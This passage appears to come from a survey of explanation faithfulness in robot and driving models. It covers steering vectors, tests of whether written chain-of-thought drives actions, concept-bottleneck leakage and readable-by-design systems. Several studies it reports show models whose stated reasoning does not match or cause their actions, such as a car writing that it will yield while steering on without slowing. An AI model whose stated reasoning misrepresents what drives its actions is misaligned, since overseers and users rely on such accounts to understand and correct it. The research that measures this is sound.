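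In simulation, activating "fast" vectors in OpenVLA made the gripper move 27.7% further on average than activating "slow" ones. The differences were statistically significant, but the standardised effect sizes ranged from about −0.09 to 1.42, so the steering had almost no effect in at least one configuration. Activating "up" vectors moved the gripper by 0.007 on average in the early layers alone, 0.086 in the late layers alone and 0.098 in all layers.

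Häon and colleagues also tested π0-FAST on a UR5 robot arm. They first trained it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket at various heights, and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate at various speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the network had to connect those differences with words it had already learned. Activating "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, and activating "slow" vectors produced the slowest predicted movements, while random vectors made little difference. But "high" and "fast" vectors had hardly any effect. The researchers suggest that the network may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast.

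The speed test was indirect. At each step, Häon and colleagues computed the movements the steered versions would have made, but the arm always carried out the unsteered movement. The height test did use the steered movements.

In both tasks, adding the descriptive word to the instruction had a weaker effect than activating the vectors. So a robot told to move slowly might hardly slow down, even though it has "slow" vectors that can slow it down when activated. If it then said "I am moving slowly because you asked me to", having those vectors would not make the statement true.

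Steering shows that forcing a feature on can change a movement, but the feature may have played no part in the movement that needs explaining. To find out, a tester would have to switch the feature off and see whether the movement changed. Häon and colleagues also found that a label can cover different behaviours, such as moving slowly with care and moving slowly because the arm is stuck, and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

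*Not All Features Are Created Equal* tested the effect of switching features off. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal values as a small number of active features at a time, to look for features associated with particular objects and actions. Removing one feature had no effect on success for 28% of the combinations of concept and task in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5 and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers think that the models spread each concept over several features, so the others can compensate when one is missing. A feature may therefore have contributed even if removing it changes nothing.

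## Testing whether a robot's stated reasoning drives its action

A robot's written reasoning, like a feature inside its network, may not have influenced the movement being explained. But written reasoning is easier to investigate, because a tester can read it and then change or delete it before the robot moves.

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced embodied chain of thought in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their model writes a fixed series of steps before each movement. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, describe a typical series:

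1. The model restates the task, such as putting a banana on a plate.
2. It writes a plan for the whole task.
3. It names the subtask it has reached.
4. It writes a short command for the arm's next movement, such as "move left".
5. It lists what it has found in the picture, including the visible objects.
6. It outputs the tokens that software turns into a movement.

Each reasoning step can draw on the camera image and on everything the model has already written. In 1,110 recorded episodes, only 8.4% of the plan changed on average from one time step to the next, while later reasoning steps changed more often. The list of objects was particularly unstable because the model sometimes changed its name for an object.

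*Do What You Say* (2025) calls a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the results of its movements the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". Checking for this mismatch tests only whether the plan and the results are consistent, so testers have to intervene to find out whether the text caused the movement.

### Tests that began with language models

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut language models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after half its reasoning, the other half probably made no difference. If it follows an inserted mistake to a wrong answer, the reasoning influenced the answer. Rewording should have no effect, so if the answer changes, the model was responding to something other than the meaning.

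Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted a hint in the prompt, for instance by making "(A)" the correct answer to every worked example, and checked whether a model that followed the hint mentioned it. A robot version could mark the correct mug with a sticker in every demonstration and then move the sticker to another mug. If the robot picks the mug with the sticker but writes that it chose it because of its colour, its stated reasoning leaves out what caused the choice.

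Madsen and colleagues (2024) used self-consistency checks, which test a model's explanation against its later answers. The model names the words its answer depends on, and the tester removes them and asks again in a new conversation. If the answer stays the same, the explanation is suspect but not necessarily wrong, because the remaining words may be enough on their own, as the blue lemon's shape was.

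Arcuschin and colleagues (2025, *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful*) later reported unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without prompts designed to mislead the model. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence for models that also process images. These models have been less self-consistent than text-only ones, and they often justify an answer after the fact or switch arguments part-way. Models trained by reinforcement learning tend to be more faithful than those trained only on examples. The paper argues that existing tests for image-processing models do not adequately examine whether the reasoning causes the answer.

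*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) directly tested whether reasoning drives action in language models that choose actions. It combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the models gave the action that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the researchers cut the text, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that matched the prompt. The reasoning therefore strongly influenced the choice, but editing it had less effect once the model already strongly preferred an action. Reasoning produced after that point may explain little about the choice, even if the model's earlier reasoning influenced it.

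### Measuring how far a movement shifts

A language model's answer usually either changes or stays the same, whereas a robot's movement can change by any amount. Duan and colleagues adapted the test that cuts reasoning short. They stopped the model after the first *i* of its *N* steps, forced it to output a movement Aᵢ, and compared this with the movement *A* that it made after all its reasoning:

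AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences in each dimension of the movement. Duan and colleagues call this action faithfulness. They interpret a large distance as showing that the movement depended on the steps the model had not yet written, so the reasoning is more faithful.

Duan and colleagues measured this over 1,000 time steps in LIBERO. Their method speeds up the model by reusing earlier text and generating several steps at once, and at most time steps it scored about as well as the original. A still faster version, which lets the arm move while the model updates its reasoning, generally scored lower. They attribute this to the delay between text and movement.

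The distance was notably small when the model had written no reasoning at all, so its movement was already fairly close to its final one. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because they started from a version of OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. This is plausible, but it weakens their measure. The model had experience of acting with no reasoning and with complete reasoning, but not with partial reasoning. The larger distances with partial reasoning may partly reflect an unfamiliar input, like the grey holes in the photographs.

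Even without that problem, a distance shows that the action is sensitive to the stated reasoning, not that the reasoning is faithful. Suppose a robot moves 5 cm left after writing all its steps. If stopping it early makes it move either 3 cm or 7 cm left, the distance is 2 cm in both cases. The distance is therefore the same whether the missing step, "move left", would have made the robot move further left or less far left. The measure also adds together changes in position, rotation and grip, although closing the gripper too soon may matter far more than a small shift. A small distance is ambiguous too, because the image and the text may each be enough to determine the movement.

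### Four models that explain their driving

A better test changes the meaning of the text and compares the result with that of a harmless rewording. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models that write reasoning and then output a path for a car. They kept the camera images fixed and edited the text in five ways:

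- They deleted it.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They inserted a mistake, such as changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right.
- They negated the decision, for instance by replacing a stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear.
- They swapped in the decision from another scene.

For each edit *T*, they calculated

effect of T = D(path after edit T, original path) − D(path after rewording, original path)

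where *D* is the average distance between corresponding points on the two paths. They also blanked the cameras to see how far each model's path moved when it lost its view of the road. The table gives the average effects in metres.

| Model | Deleted | Filler | Mistake | Negated | Swapped | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
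| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

ORION's figures come from a different collection of driving scenes from the others.

These results show that a test that only removes text can be misleading. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning moved its path by 0.67 m, but giving it the decision from another scene moved the path by only 0.11 m, so the text's meaning mattered much less than its presence. If a large response to missing text counted as faithfulness, AutoVLA would score well and Alpamayo-1.5 would score very low. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text shifted its path hardly any more than rewording did, although all three changes of meaning had clear effects.

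Alpamayo-1.5 therefore has a version of the lemon problem. It could drive much the same path without its reasoning, but false reasoning could still push it off course. If the car writes that it is nudging right because of a stopped truck, that sentence can influence its path, but the car might well have nudged right without it.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasoning and action is weak, because changing the meaning of the reasoning had at most about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That standard is harsh, since a car that faithfully followed a change from a nudge left to a nudge right might need to shift its path by only a metre or so, while a car without cameras could stray much further. The comparison between models is also uneven. The edits covered the whole sentence of reasoning in Alpamayo, but only the stated rationale for the action in AutoVLA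 and only the justification that followed a recommended action in ORION. In those last two models, the unedited text may still have supported the original decision.

The same study also checked whether the models' unedited reasoning matched their actions. When AutoVLA's reasoning included a plan to go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in the other. The paths matched the reasoning in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance.

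AutoVLA is thus the most consistent of the three, yet changing the meaning of its reasoning had little effect. One possible reason is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path. The two could then agree even if the text didn't influence the path, which is why consistency doesn't prove faithfulness.

The poor result for the Alpamayo models is harder to interpret. Their reasoning often describes small nudges around obstacles, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. Their text may also affect speed more than steering. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo-1.5 approached a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced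 this with a correct sentence about stopping for the arrow, the car slowed down. The closest of its six predicted paths was then 2.02 m from the recorded path on average, compared with 8.83 m before. Manalu and colleagues report averages that combine changes of speed and direction, so we cannot tell from them whether the text affects speed more than steering.

*VLADriveBench* (2026), another set of tests for driving models, also found that Alpamayo-1.5 depends on its stated reasoning more than ORION does. It points out that this makes errors in the reasoning dangerous, because they can affect steering and braking. ORION is less affected by such errors, but its stated reasoning is not a reliable explanation of what it does.

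### Changing the road instead of the text

Testers can also alter the scene and let the model write new reasoning. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove an object that a model had given as a reason for its manoeuvre, such as a stopped truck. The software also filled in the background and removed shadows and reflections, which avoids some of the problems caused by leaving grey holes in the image. They removed 104 to 164 such objects for each of three models.

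The new reasoning never treated the removed object as still present. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the reasoning drove the path, and the paths did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

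Foutter and colleagues added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. A language model then judged whether the reasoning and the path produced by the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 each responded appropriately. The reasoning did so in 16.9% of cases and the path in 15.4%, but both did so together, with the path change attributable to the hazard, in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. When a cyclist appeared in the road, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. The model had not been trained on computer-generated images, so Foutter and colleagues treat the figures as a rough indication. The results still show that either the reasoning or the path can respond to a hazard without the other, so the two should be scored together.

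### Two tests of the same robot arm

Results for DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls robot arms, seem to conflict. The model writes a short description of the scene and its next intention, then outputs ten small movements at once. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) presents reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks, as a way to link this reasoning causally to success.

Karnik and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning in 100 simulated episodes. They used LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting, textures and distracting objects. The model completed the following percentages of tasks:

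| Reasoning supplied | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Model's own | 86% |
| Correct description of the scene and action | 89% |
| False claims about what the gripper held | 87% |
| False names for objects | 87% |
| Reversed actions, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The edits changed the gripper command in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited sequences, but correct reasoning did not bring the gripper measurably closer to its target, and reversed reasoning did not keep it away. Because the text affected the movement without directing it, a large score on a measure like that of Duan and colleagues would have been misleading here too.

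Karnik and colleagues also compared what the model wrote about its gripper with what the gripper did. When the unedited reasoning stated an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved the stated way by more than 2 mm in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way by more than 2 mm in 14.9%, and less than that in the remaining 76.1%. The small movements do not necessarily indicate a problem, because a robot may write that it intends to grasp a bowl while its arm is still on the way there, and fingers that already hold the bowl cannot close much further. Movements in the wrong direction are better evidence of a problem. After an intention to release, the fingers closed almost three times as often as they opened.

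Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, reached a different conclusion about the same model. They used LIBERO's Goal set, where only language identifies the task. They replaced object names throughout the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". In the crucial condition, the model received a false instruction but the reasoning that it would have written for the true one. Each result covers 600 episodes:

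| Instruction | Reasoning | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Written from the true instruction | 97.3% |
| True | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| False | Written from the false instruction | 11.5% |
| False | Written from the true instruction | 59.3% |

Supplying correct reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 59.3% and helped on all ten tasks. This is good evidence that the arm can act on the content of the text, because supplying it would have made no difference if the text merely repeated what the camera showed.

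Trinh and colleagues predicted before the experiment that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the normal level, but the gap was 38 points. Either the false instruction still influenced the arm directly, or the conflict between instruction and reasoning disrupted its movements, or the procedure lowered the success rate. Inserting the reasoning text left duplicate markers around it, and in one check, reinserting the model's own unchanged reasoning slightly altered the first movement.

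They also lacked a condition with the false instruction and no reasoning. "Turn on the cream cheese box" still contains "turn on", which suggests the stove, so some of the improvement may have come from removing the false reasoning rather than from supplying the true reasoning. Removing the false reasoning is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, but the missing condition would show how much it explains.

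The two studies mostly tested different things. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the model could work out what to do without its reasoning, whereas Trinh and colleagues made the reasoning the only text that still named the right object. Reasoning text can strongly influence the action when the other inputs fail and still be unnecessary when they work. When a robot explains an ordinary movement, its other inputs are working, so the result from Karnik and colleagues is more relevant to whether a user should believe the explanation.

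The difference in design does not fully explain the studies' different results, because Trinh and colleagues also replaced object names in the reasoning while leaving the instruction correct. This lowered performance by 20.8 points in the Goal set. In earlier runs, the drop was 19.3 points in the Goal set, 6.2 in the Spatial set, 4.7 on long tasks and 3.2 in the Object set, or about 8 points on average. Karnik and colleagues' results for false object names are compatible with any change from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain. If their 100 episodes covered the four sets evenly, the studies still disagree slightly, because an 8-point loss is outside that range. The studies used different edits and simulated scenes, and testing both kinds of edit on the same Goal tasks would settle whether those differences are the reason.

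Another model, GraspVLA, depends far more on its written reasoning. According to Trinh and colleagues, a study called TRAP paired the model's reasoning for one task with an instruction for another. The robot completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none. The written reasoning therefore determined which task the robot performed, at least when it conflicted with the instruction.

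### Reasoning that helps without explaining

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) illustrates why the distinction between functional and faithful reasoning matters in practice. It trained models to write out reasoning, sometimes leaving the reasoning out, and then had them act without writing any. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, these models completed about 90%, as did models that wrote out all their reasoning. Both did better than a standard model. Adding extra tokens without reasoning content did not help.

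Much of the benefit on those tasks therefore came from learning to reason rather than from writing the reasoning down at the moment of action. The training may have improved the network's internal representation of objects and goals. A model trained this way could write a sensible sentence about the lemon and then move using that improved representation, without using the sentence. This does not prove that written reasoning has no effect on a model's actions. On tasks with a real robot, the model that wrote out its reasoning in full still performed best, although it was about three times slower, so the text may have helped there.

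Duan and colleagues found a similar trade-off between speed and how closely the robot's actions follow its written reasoning. The original model took about five seconds per step and completed 70.3% of tasks in simulation. The version that moved before its reasoning was up to date took 0.7 seconds per step and completed 77.5%, but anyone reading its reasoning as it worked might have seen an outdated account.

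Rewarding a model for good performance does not guarantee that it will use its written reasoning, because it can earn the reward by producing the right movement some other way. *DeepThinkVLA* reports that a model trained only to imitate written reasoning was no more robust than one without reasoning. When the researchers changed how the simulated robot's actions took effect, the two models' success rates fell by 32.0 and 31.6 percentage points. The researchers therefore added rewards for completing tasks. But Karnik and colleagues tested a version trained with such rewards and found that it did as well when its reasoning was replaced with gibberish.

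Foutter and colleagues found a similar disconnection between reasoning and driving in the Alpamayo models. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator compared the reasoning of a version trained on examples with that of the same version after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted a better path even where its reasoning was no better or the annotator preferred the earlier version's, so better driving was a poor sign of better reasoning.

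Some designs don't use written reasoning. Wu and colleagues built a model that first produces a set of internal vectors, which it never turns into words, and uses them to guide a longer sequence of movements. During training, a second copy of the network also had to predict the right movements from these vectors, to ensure that they carried reusable information. On LIBERO-PRO, the model's average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. The gain was larger when objects had moved (from 26.8% to 39.3%) and when the task had changed (from 24.8% to 37.1%).

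These vectors probably influence the movement more directly than a sentence would, because the design gives each short movement no route that bypasses them. But they can't serve as an explanation until someone works out what they represent. Wu and colleagues warn that better actions do not show that the reasoning behind them is good. Their model also illustrates a risk of relying on written reasoning for transparency, since developers have a reason to drop the text if vectors work better.

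### What developers claim and what they have tested

Developers often present a robot's written reasoning as evidence of how it decides what to do. Google DeepMind's claim that *Gemini Robotics 1.5* is more interpretable rests on qualitative evidence. The model makes better progress on tasks when it reasons first, but this does not establish that the displayed text produced the movement, since other models have learned from reasoning and then acted without it.

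Trinh and colleagues report that Zawalski and colleagues, who introduced embodied chain of thought, let people correct the robot's reasoning once per attempt and fed the corrected text back into the model. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80%. This supports the claim that a person can steer the robot by correcting its stated reasoning. It gives weaker support to the claim that uncorrected text explains the robot's behaviour, because a correction supplies information the model lacked or had got wrong.

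The developers of a system like Gemini Robotics 1.5 could use existing methods to test the stronger claim, that the robot's stated reasoning drives its action. If the robot writes that it will move its gripper left towards the clothes, they could reword the sentence, delete it, and replace "left" with "right" in separate trials, keeping the camera image the same. They could then record which way the arm moves as well as how far. They would need to include scenes with clothes on both sides, so that the robot had something to reach for in either direction.

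## Systems in which the explanation is part of the computation

A robot can move without using its written reasoning because the camera image also affects its movement by other routes. Some designers close those routes, so that the decision must pass through a step that people can read. If the label "lemon" depends on the picture only through "yellow" and "oval", those two words accurately describe at least the last part of the decision. This design follows Rudin's advice to build models that people can read directly. How much the readable step explains depends on where it comes, since the part before it is usually another neural network.

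### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers in two parts. The first part, *g*, turns a picture *x* into scores for concepts that people have chosen in advance. The second, *f*, turns those scores into a label:

label = f(g(x))

The picture can affect the label only through the concepts, which is similar to what Foutter and colleagues require of a faithful driving model. However, someone has to annotate every training picture with its concepts as well as its label.

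One of their two tasks was to name the species in photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The second part was a single linear layer, so anyone can see how much each attribute counts towards each species. Koh and colleagues trained the parts in three ways:

- **Independent.** Each part learns separately, and *f* learns from the true concepts.
- **Sequential.** *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the concepts that *g* predicts.
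- **Joint.** Both parts learn together, minimising the error in the label plus λ times the error in the concepts. With a small λ, the model gains little by keeping its concepts accurate.

| Training | Species wrong | Attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept layer, so its last figure comes from probes used afterwards to estimate the attributes from its internal values. In the bird task, adding the readable step lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. In the other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, it did not lower accuracy, probably because radiologists define those grades by concepts such as bone spurs. Household objects such as mugs have no official list of defining attributes, so a household robot is more likely to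 lose accuracy, as in the bird task.

The main benefit is that a tester can overwrite a concept and recompute the label. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. A tester can check an explanation such as "if the fruit had not scored as yellow, the label would not have been 'lemon'" in the same way. Koh and colleagues stress that such a statement is about the model's score, not the fruit. Painting a real lemon blue could change its other scores too.

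They also tested whether the models relied on the background. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in another during the test. The ordinary network misnamed 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models. However, the joint and independent models still got more than twice as many attributes wrong as on the original photographs. The background had probably affected the concept scores themselves, and someone reading those scores would not have been able to tell.

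Koh and colleagues labelled every bird of a species with the same attributes because the original annotations were noisy. The first part of the model could therefore learn to recognise a crow and then output the attributes that crows usually have. The explanation "It is a crow because its wings are black" would correctly describe the second part, but the first part would have scored the wings as black because the bird looked like a crow.

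### Information that leaks past the concepts

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a robot has to tell lemons from an equal number of lemon-shaped soaps. All of them are yellow, but the lemons are always in a bowl and the soaps never are. A jointly trained model could score "yellow" at 0.95 when it detects a bowl and 0.85 when it does not. Both scores count as "yellow", so its concept accuracy is perfect, yet the second part of the model can separate lemons from soaps by the difference between the scores. The robot would explain that the object is a lemon because it is yellow, although it had used the bowl to tell them apart.

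Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses that information to predict "male". According to the paper, leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly harm performance.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with information theory. Write *I* for the information that one quantity gives about another, and *H* for the uncertainty about the label before anyone has seen the concepts. The leakage of one concept is

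leakage = [ I(predicted concept, label) − I(true concept, label) ] / H(label)

with negative values set to 0. In the soap example, the true concept gives no information about the label because everything is yellow, while the predicted score gives all of it. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. A companion measure records how much extra information the predicted concepts give about each other.

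Two models from Parisini and colleagues show how little ordinary accuracy reveals about whether a model uses its named concepts. Both classified pictures of simple solids, with perfect accuracy on concepts and labels to three decimal places. They differed only in λ, which was 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared each model with a final part trained on true concepts. The model with the higher λ did equally well, but the other was 67.4 percentage points less accurate because its final part had learned to use something other than the named concepts.

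Such a drop reliably indicates leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck, but its absence does not rule leakage out. The new measure of leakage correlated with the size of the drop on all eight datasets, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84, so it is useful but does not replace the intervention.

Raising λ reduces leakage only to a minimum that depends on the type of model, and training often fails when λ is too high. A stronger remedy is to train the parts independently and round each concept to yes or no before the second part receives it. The lemon then scores 1 for "yellow" with or without its bowl. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the rounding as an improvised version of the information bottleneck, a more general principle that a concept's representation should keep all the information about the concept and nothing else.

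Both remedies can lower accuracy, because leakage arises partly from having too few concepts for the task. Without the decimal values for the bowl, the robot cannot tell lemons from soaps until its designers add a concept that separates them, such as a pitted skin. Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete set of concepts among the main causes of leakage.

Concept embedding models, a newer design, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which raises their accuracy but allows more leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run for each. Leakage about the label was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. The fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Since a model can score near zero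 even when its concepts played no part in the decision, a tester should also check that changing a concept changes the predicted label.

Even without leakage, a bottleneck does not show how the model arrived at "yellow". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc explanation methods to the first part of the model and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the pictures. Post-hoc methods also have faults, so a better test would be to hide the bowl and see whether the score for "yellow" changes.

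### Rules on top of NICO's detector

The Hamburg group added its readable step after recognition instead of inside it. NICO's object detector, a network called RetinaNet, draws boxes around the things in a picture and gives each a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Kerzel and colleagues trained it on 350 computer-generated pictures of 18 household objects. On real photographs, it often found one object twice under different names. They therefore passed its output to a small reasoning module with two rules:

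1. If two boxes overlap by more than 85%, keep the one with the higher confidence. The overlap is the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.
2. Report objects with a confidence of at least 0.7 as found, and those between 0.5 and 0.7 as perhaps found.

The robot can put both rules into words. In one example, it says that it found a lemon with a confidence of 0.77, but that the lemon's box overlapped with that of a peach, which had a confidence of 0.93. This is a faithful account of why the robot did not report a lemon, because the rule discarded the lemon for that reason. The rule would have kept the lemon if it had scored 0.95.

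The sentence does not explain why the detector gave the peach a score of 0.93, and Kerzel and colleagues say the method offers no insight into RetinaNet. The sentence can still help, because a user who hears that the robot confuses two fruits can move one of them away.

They tested the rules on 20 photographs containing 119 objects. At the 0.7 threshold, the overlap rule reduced false detections from about 13% to 11%, but the share of objects found also fell from 59% to 53%, which suggests that the rule sometimes discarded the correct label and kept the wrong one. Its effect on precision, the share of detections that were correct, is uncertain because the paper's table shows a rise from 88% to 89%, but the text gives the starting figure as 92%.

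These rules need a detector that outputs labelled boxes, so they cannot explain the network that takes a picture and directly controls NICO's arm. Kerzel and colleagues made a Grad-CAM map for that network, but the map is not a step in the computation, since the arm would move identically without it. The map covers only a shoulder joint, so it could also miss a distractor that affected only the wrist.

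### Putting influential neurons into words

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, take an intermediate approach. They leave the classifier unchanged but build the sentence from parts of it that helped to produce the label. Their system works as follows:

1. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network, picks the ten neurons that contributed most. A neuron here is a filter that responds to one kind of visual pattern.
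2. A second program, MILAN, finds the training pictures that activate each neuron most strongly and writes a short phrase for what they have in common, such as "gushes of water".
3. The system divides the picture into a grid of three by three and notes where each neuron was more than half as active as at its peak.
4. The language model GPT-4 turns the phrases and positions into a paragraph.

In the test, people read an explanation and then covered the parts of the picture it mentioned, left only those parts visible, or chose up to five of the network's neurons to switch off. The table shows how often the predicted label changed. The two comparison systems write explanations without using the classifier's neurons.

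| System | Mentioned parts covered | Only mentioned parts visible | Chosen neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% | 19% |
| Neuron-based explanations | 88% | 66% | 66% |

A faithful explanation should score high in the first and last columns and low in the middle one. The neuron-based explanations did best on all three, but some of their lead may come from the way the test was set up. People chose the neurons from a list labelled with MILAN's phrases, and the new system's paragraphs paraphrase those phrases, so people could choose neurons by matching the wording. The paragraphs were also much longer than the other explanations, which may have led people to cover more of the picture, up to the limit of half its area. Covering random areas of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from the amount covered.

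In the middle column, the label still changed in two out of three cases, so the parts mentioned were usually not enough to produce the original label. The white rectangles may have caused some of these changes, as the grey holes did in deletion tests.

The wording of an explanation can also differ from what drove the decision. MILAN describes what activates a neuron most strongly in general, which may not be what activated it in a particular image. According to one explanation of a lakeside photograph, the model detected volcanoes, but the neuron may respond to any mountain. In a separate check of the final step, readers found claims that the neuron data did not support in 8% of the paragraphs and omissions in 44%, though omissions were to be expected because GPT-4 was instructed to summarise.

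The method does not alter the classifier and so does not reduce its accuracy, but the tests used a small network that labelled only 41.4% of the validation pictures correctly. Wojciechowski and colleagues do not claim that their explanations are completely faithful, and note that both the selection of neurons and MILAN's phrases are sometimes wrong.

### Words as small classifiers

The clearest example of a readable computation for understanding utterances is the words-as-classifiers model, which Casey Kennington and David Schlangen introduced in 2015. Each word has a small classifier that scores how well the word fits an object. The classifier for "red" learns from objects that people called red and from others they did not. It multiplies each of an object's features, such as colour and shape, by a weight, adds the results, and uses the logistic function σ to convert the sum to a score between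 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks for the "red mug" and the table holds a red mug, a blue mug and a red bowl. All numbers in this example are invented. The two words have these classifiers:

red = σ(8 × redness − 4)

mug = σ(6 × handle − 3)

The red mug has a redness of 0.9, which gives σ(3.2) = 0.96 for "red". The model scores every object this way and divides each word's scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. It then averages each object's scores across the words.

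| Object | Redness | Handle | Score for "red" | Score for "mug" | Share for "red" | Share for "mug" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Blue mug | 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Red bowl | 0.8 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The robot picks the red mug and can explain the choice from the same table. If the person had said only "mug", the two mugs would have tied, so "I took this one because you said red" is true. "Because you said mug" needs qualifying, since with "red" alone the red mug would still have outscored the bowl, by 0.50 to 0.48, because it is slightly redder. Adding "mug" raised the lead from 0.02 to 0.24 without changing the winner. A robot could report both facts, and a listener could check them by arithmetic, whereas answering the same questions about a VLA requires thousands of simulated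 episodes.

This explanation covers how the robot uses the objects' features to choose between them, but not how it obtained a redness of 0.9 or decided that an object has a handle. Simple measurements of colour can stay readable, but detecting a handle in a cluttered kitchen probably needs a neural network. If the features were the hundreds of unnamed values inside such a network, each word would still have its own score, but a person could not interpret the word's weights.

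The model also handles a narrower range of language than a VLA is meant to. Kennington and Schlangen handle relations such as "left of" with classifiers over pairs of objects, but averaging ignores word order. "The mug on the red tray" and "the red mug on the tray" contain the same words, so a robot needs some grammatical analysis to distinguish them. "Not red" is even harder, because "not" doesn't describe a property of an object.

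A robot could combine this model with a concept bottleneck, which would supply scores for properties such as "red" and "has a handle" from the camera image. Its explanation would then link the person's words to named properties of the objects. It would not explain how the robot reached each score, such as why an object scored as red. But the scores would be easier to check than the robot's choice of the mug, because the user can look at the object and see whether it is red. The combined system would also have the leakage problem if the word classifiers learned from unrounded concept scores.

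### Facts from a knowledge base, phrased by a language model

An explanation of a whole task needs facts about events as well as objects. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* takes these facts from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations with rules for drawing conclusions. In its test, a robot arm and one person inspected trays of 12 metal computer-drive cases 18 times. When the robot's defect detector was not confident about a case, the robot left that case to the person.

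For each run, the system recorded the time taken, the number of inspections and how often the robot had registered doubt. Rules then compared the runs and classified a run as typical if all three values lay within the narrowest range that held at least 68% of the runs, and as atypical otherwise. A program turned the stored facts into sentences, and a language model with 20 billion parameters shortened them, cutting the most detailed comparisons from about 1,789 words to 132 on average.

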